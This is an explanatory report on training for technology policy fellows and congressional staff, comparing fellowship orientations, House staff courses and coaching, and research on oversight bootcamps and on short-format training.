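Lin also missed having numbers to show whether her work had any effect. Even inside Congress, she often could not tell why one bill suddenly moved and another did not. She and another TechCongress fellow later began building a tool to map the influences on policy.

A physicist named Nesselrodt, who worked for Representative John Garamendi of California through an older science fellowship, told APS News (2026) that a busy day could bring 10 or 11 meetings. In one day the office met every water agency in California. Burke also thought meetings with constituents were underrated, because one with a university in the district had shaped the bills he worked on.

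A fellow can learn a particular member's habits only by working in the office. Burke wrote that some members follow fixed procedures and others text their staff for an opinion. Nesselrodt had to learn what mattered to Garamendi before he could cut a long report down to something the congressman would use. Because of a flood in New Mexico, Nickelson rewrote hearing questions one morning while brushing her teeth.

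Even fellows with policy experience need this kind of learning. Lars Erik Schönander had worked at a think tank before joining the staff of the Senate Small Business Committee, and had felt strange advising Congress without knowing what making policy there was like. Schönander wrote for TechCongress that the main lesson of the fellowship was how to manage bureaucracy and still get things done.

All of these fellows worked in Congress, and agency work may call for different preparation. Georgetown University's *Alumni Profiles* describes Brian O'Neil, a Horizon fellow bound for the executive branch, but he had not yet started his first placement, at a think tank. Neil Chilson was not a fellow, but he worked inside an agency as chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission. In a May 2026 interview with Zwetsloot for Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Launchpad*, he said engineers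 new to policy tend to treat a law like computer code, as if it would carry itself out. They define a term and are then surprised that a state attorney general with different motives might read it differently.

Chilson thought Horizon helped with this problem, but he was due to speak at a Horizon event that August, so he is not a neutral judge. He also said there was no great curriculum for translating between technology and policy, and that "some of it is just experience".

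Zwetsloot's approach is partly consistent with this. A chart he uses to train Horizon fellows starts with people who don't know what they don't know, and the first step is to make them aware of their gaps. He told readers of the Horizon Institute for Public Service that a staffer has to find expertise more than have it, an idea he took from a colleague who had been a fellow in Congress. This kind of training can't teach a fellow what a particular senator wants, but it might lead the fellow to ask sooner.

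## How does this training compare with learning on the job?

Ordinary congressional staff mostly learn by doing the work, because nobody requires them to train for it first. House staff must take courses on ethics, cybersecurity and workplace rights, but these don't cover tasks such as writing a hearing memo. The House's chief administrative officer told a House committee in 2021 that staff arrive without job-specific training and learn "through trial and error and observation". Roddy Flynn, who became a chief of staff in 2018, found little training when he looked for it and joined a text chain in which new chiefs of staff answered each other's questions, according to Roll Call's *‘No training’ is a common staff complaint. Meet the Congress coaches* (2021).

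Senior staff are only partly happy with the result. Goldschmidt (2017), in *State of the Congress*, surveyed them for the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices. Of those who answered, 83% called it very important for staff to have adequate knowledge and skills, but 15% were very satisfied that they did. That was the widest gap among the 11 aspects of Congress in the survey. Another 40% were somewhat satisfied, for a total of 55%. The Partnership for Public Service, another nonprofit, later reported that only 15% were satisfied, leaving out the word "very".

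*State of the Congress 2024* (Goldschmidt, 2024) found almost the same result, with 84% saying adequate staff skills were very important and 54% satisfied. The comparable earlier figure is 55%, not 15%, so there is no sign of a big improvement. Only 138 of about 2,700 invited staffers replied, and the new percentages leave out people with no opinion. The survey also can't show that a lack of training causes the dissatisfaction. Staff on Capitol Hill stayed 3.1 years on average in 2019, according to the Partnership for Public Service, which means many leave soon after they become good at the job.

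### Training during the job

The House has offered more help since 2017, when the Office of the Chief Administrative Officer launched the Congressional Staff Academy. In the first half of 2026, the academy ran 425 in-person sessions with total attendance of 5,846, according to the office's *Semiannual Report* (2026). Required courses made up about 88% of the training that staff completed. The three best-attended courses were on confidence, communication and trust, which are useful in almost any workplace.

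The House has coaches who teach staffers how to do their jobs. The program started in 2021 with four former staffers who, according to Roll Call, had 64 years of congressional experience between them. In the first half of 2026 the coaches held 816 confidential one-on-one consultations and 130 classes, including a new one called "How to Be a House Legislative Assistant". These figures show that staffers use the coaches, but they don't measure whether staffers do their jobs better afterwards. A staffer can bring a coach a problem that came up that morning, whereas a fellowship has to guess months ahead what its fellows will need.

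Staff often can't find time for training once they have a job. One told the Partnership for Public Service, "I just don't have time", and said supervisors who needed leadership training had no time for it either. Attendance at the academy's sessions in early 2026 was about half the number of registrations, which fits that complaint. Other staff didn't know the courses existed. Fellows in orientation have no hearing to prepare for, so they can finish the course, but they also have no real task to practice on.

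### Who pays for skills that only Congress wants?

The closest quantitative study, *Expertise Acquisition in Congress* (2023), covers serving staff who volunteered for training in oversight. Fong, Lowande and Rauh matched congressional payroll records with application and attendance lists from 2011 to 2021. The version published online in the American Journal of Political Science in 2024 has the same main figures. Fong's CV lists a year with Senator Mike Lee on APSA's fellowship.

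The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, ran the training with two other nonprofits. The monthly seminars lasted about an hour. Each bootcamp had 18 to 32 participants and lasted about 12 hours over two days. Current and former staffers taught them to plan hearings, interview witnesses and write questions. Participants worked in groups and acted out parts of an investigation.

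Fong and colleagues asked why a busy staffer would bother with training. They borrowed the economist Gary Becker's distinction between skills that many employers want and skills that only one employer wants. Someone who learns to manage people can use that skill almost anywhere, so their employer has to pay them more or lose them. Because the worker gains from the training, they will do it in the evenings. Congressional ethics rules are useful in few other jobs, so Congress can keep a staffer who learns them without giving a raise. That staffer gains little and will train only if the office contributes, for example by giving them time off.

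In a model in the paper's appendix, training raises a staffer's value to Congress by 1, but that value falls by a share Δ outside Congress. Training also takes time and effort that the staffer values at *c*. Congress pays people just enough to stop them leaving, so a trained staffer gains 1 − Δ whether they stay or go. They will train without help only if 1 − Δ is at least *c*. If *c* is 0.3 and the skill keeps half its value elsewhere, the staffer gains 0.5 and trains without help. If the skill keeps only a tenth of its value, the staffer gains 0.1, and the office has to cover the other 0.2. An office whose member may soon leave has less time to benefit from the training, so it is less willing to pay.

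When a member leaves Congress, the staff usually have to find other work. In the typical office of a member who lost an election, 30% of the staff still worked in Congress at the end of the following year, compared with 68% where the member won. Staff who expect to lose their jobs should want more oversight training if the skill is useful elsewhere, and less if it is useful only in Congress. We can therefore find out which kind of skill it is by checking whether these staff seek more training or less.

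Offices whose member was staying sent 36% more staff to the training than offices in a member's final term, though Fong and colleagues call that a rough calculation. Their more careful one compares each member's final term with the same member's earlier terms. It also shows a drop, of 0.015 staffers per session, when the average office sent 0.025. Another test gave weaker support. About two more House staffers attended when a session fell during a break, when offices could more easily spare them, but Senate attendance did not increase.

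The theory may explain why outside nonprofits pay to train fellows. A fellow is in much the same position as a staffer whose member is about to retire. The office expects to lose the fellow within a year, and the fellow doesn't know whether a job in Congress will follow, so neither has much reason to pay for lessons on committee jurisdiction. Fong and colleagues did not test this. Some visiting fellows attended the oversight sessions, but they were among the people the researchers couldn't match to payroll records.

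By the same reasoning, subsidies matter less for memo writing. Fong and colleagues count business writing among the skills that many employers value, so an engineer who wants to leave a technology company for a think tank already has a reason to learn it.

### Did the bootcamps teach people anything?

Fong and colleagues tested what people learned at one bootcamp in February 2020. They sent a first survey to 195 staffers, some of whom were about to attend. Only 56 completed it, and 34 also completed the second survey. The surveys included four questions on the rules and strategies of oversight, with a penalty for wrong answers. Attendees improved by about one correct answer relative to non-attendees.

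The result is encouraging but could easily be luck. Its p-value was 0.11, which means a difference at least this large would turn up about 11% of the time even if the bootcamp had taught nothing. Researchers usually want that figure below 5%. People were also not assigned to the bootcamp at random, and attendees took the first survey in person and the second online, while the others took both online.

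The pandemic delayed the follow-up from six weeks to the end of July. If the gain was real, it had lasted about five months, which is long enough to help a fellow who trains in January and staffs a first hearing in the spring. But the survey measured only whether respondents remembered a rule about whistleblowers, not whether they could run a good investigation.

The bootcamps cover similar subjects to TechCongress's orientation and are also taught by experienced staffers, but about four in five of the attendees whom the researchers could match to payroll records already held policy jobs in Congress. These attendees knew how an office worked and could use a lesson as soon as they returned to work. A newcomer has more to learn from the same class but might understand less of it.

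### Do trained people stay longer?

Fong and colleagues wrote that staffers who receive training stay in Congress "substantially longer than those who do not". But their comparison grouped people who attended the training with people who only showed interest in it. This combined group left Congress at a rate about 30% lower than other staff, after the researchers adjusted for pay and type of job.

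People who attended a bootcamp left Congress about 24% faster than applicants who didn't attend, though the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Seminars showed no clear difference. If bootcamps kept people in Congress, attendees should have stayed longer than the applicants who missed out. A simpler explanation is that people who plan a career in Congress are the ones who sign up for training. Fong and colleagues suspect that the applicants who missed out got similar training elsewhere. That is possible, but the result still wouldn't be evidence that bootcamps keep people in Congress.

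POGO interpreted the study more favorably, announcing that its training increased how long staff stay, although the same article reported that people who were interested but never attended had stayed longest. It also argued that more training would probably make staff stay even longer. But the study links staying longer with wanting training, and offering more places would not make more people want it.

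The fellowships' own figures have the same problem. Horizon, for example, reports in the call Binghamton University reprinted that 90% of its alumni are in policy and government jobs. People apply to Horizon because they want that kind of career, and Horizon picks the strongest applicants. Some of the finalists it turned down must have found policy jobs anyway. If 60% of them did (an invented figure), the fellowship could account for about 30 of the 90 percentage points.

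TechCongress's figures are lower, but they aren't directly comparable because TechCongress counts only jobs as congressional staff. In June 2025, TechCongress (2025) reported that 30 of its 123 fellows (24%) had taken such jobs. *From Fellows to Staffers* (TechCongress, 2025) reports that by December the total was 35 of 130 (27%). The 35 is cumulative, so it may include fellows who have since left those jobs.

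TechCongress once hoped that a third of its new fellows would convert. When it set that goal, either 15 or about 20 of its first 65 fellows had converted, according to news reports. Depending on which count is right, 15 to 20 of the 65 fellows since then have converted, or 23% to 31%, so it has come fairly close. TechCongress also selects for people likely to stay. Khan writes that it wants to know what drives an applicant to work in Congress. A fellow whose member loses an election can't convert in that office, however good the training was.

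Comparing fellows with rejected finalists would remove some of this bias, but it wouldn't isolate the effect of the training. Every fellow also gets a salary, introductions and experience, sometimes a year or more of it. Any of these could matter more than a few weeks of classes.

### Short courses outside Congress

The best-known comparison from another field is *Null effects of boot camps and short-format training for PhD students in life sciences* (Feldon et al., 2017), which followed 294 doctoral students at 53 American institutions. Some had taken a short, intensive course meant to help them develop research skills faster and settle in, and others had not. The two groups showed no statistically significant difference across 115 measures of skill, productivity and integration into academic life.

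This finding is a reason to be cautious about judging a bootcamp by how much its participants liked it. Earlier studies called such courses effective largely because students valued them, and most of the praise for fellowship orientations also rests on participants' opinions. But students in this study were not assigned to the courses at random. If universities steered less prepared students towards them, those students' weaker start could have hidden a real benefit.

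The finding applies only partly to policy fellowships. Doctoral students have years to catch up, so a head start of a few weeks could disappear before anyone measured it. The same head start might be useful to a fellow who spends less than a year in an office. Research skill also takes years to build, while an engineer can learn in an afternoon which committee handles spectrum auctions. The study is therefore better evidence about whether three weeks of training can make someone good at policy than about whether it can give them a basic orientation.

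### Three weeks out of 52

In this invented example, a fellow has a 52-week term and works at half speed while learning the job. Without training, the learning period lasts 12 weeks, so the fellow loses six weeks of work. A three-week orientation takes up three weeks of the term before the fellow reaches the office. It saves working time overall only if it cuts the half-speed period from 12 weeks to less than six, which recovers more than the three weeks spent in training.

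That is harder for people who learn quickly. A fellow who would have needed eight weeks must now take less than two. In the 2018 TechCongress evaluation, fellows and supervisors said that fellows could take on significant work within two months, so the eight-week example may be closer to reality.

The calculation is different for the office, because the fellowship pays for the three weeks of training, while a beginner takes up the office's own staff time. Suppose a colleague spends four hours a week correcting the fellow's work, and training cuts the learning period from 12 weeks to eight. The trained fellow does a week less work over the term than an untrained one, but the colleague saves 16 hours. A busy legislative director might happily accept that.

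This comparison doesn't count how training may help fellows find the right office or persuade an office to take a chance on someone new to policy. A fellowship could reasonably keep an orientation that did those things well, even if it failed the working-time test.

### What to learn before, and what to learn on the job

Nobody has taught the same skill to similar fellows both in training and on the job and compared the results, so decisions about what to teach beforehand have to rest on the interviews and on what the skills require. Training beforehand seems to suit knowledge that is much the same in every office, such as committee jurisdiction, the path of a bill and the standard parts of a memo. A teacher can explain these once to 16 people, so 16 sets of colleagues don't have to. Fellows also need some of this knowledge to choose an office, which they do before they start work.

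Fellows learn anything that depends on particular people, such as a senator's habits, better on the job than in training. The same is probably true of political judgement. Engineers can learn in a class that a technically better bill may lose, but they have to see a few good ideas fail before they can predict which ones will.

Fellows need both training and experience on the job to learn to question a lobbyist or draft an oversight letter. The bootcamps' group work and role-play let them make their first mistakes where they do no harm, but the skills fade without use. Some of TechCongress's 2026 fellows may have waited two months after orientation to write their first real letter, because matching came in between. An hour with a former staffer in the first week of the placement might help more with these skills than another day of orientation.
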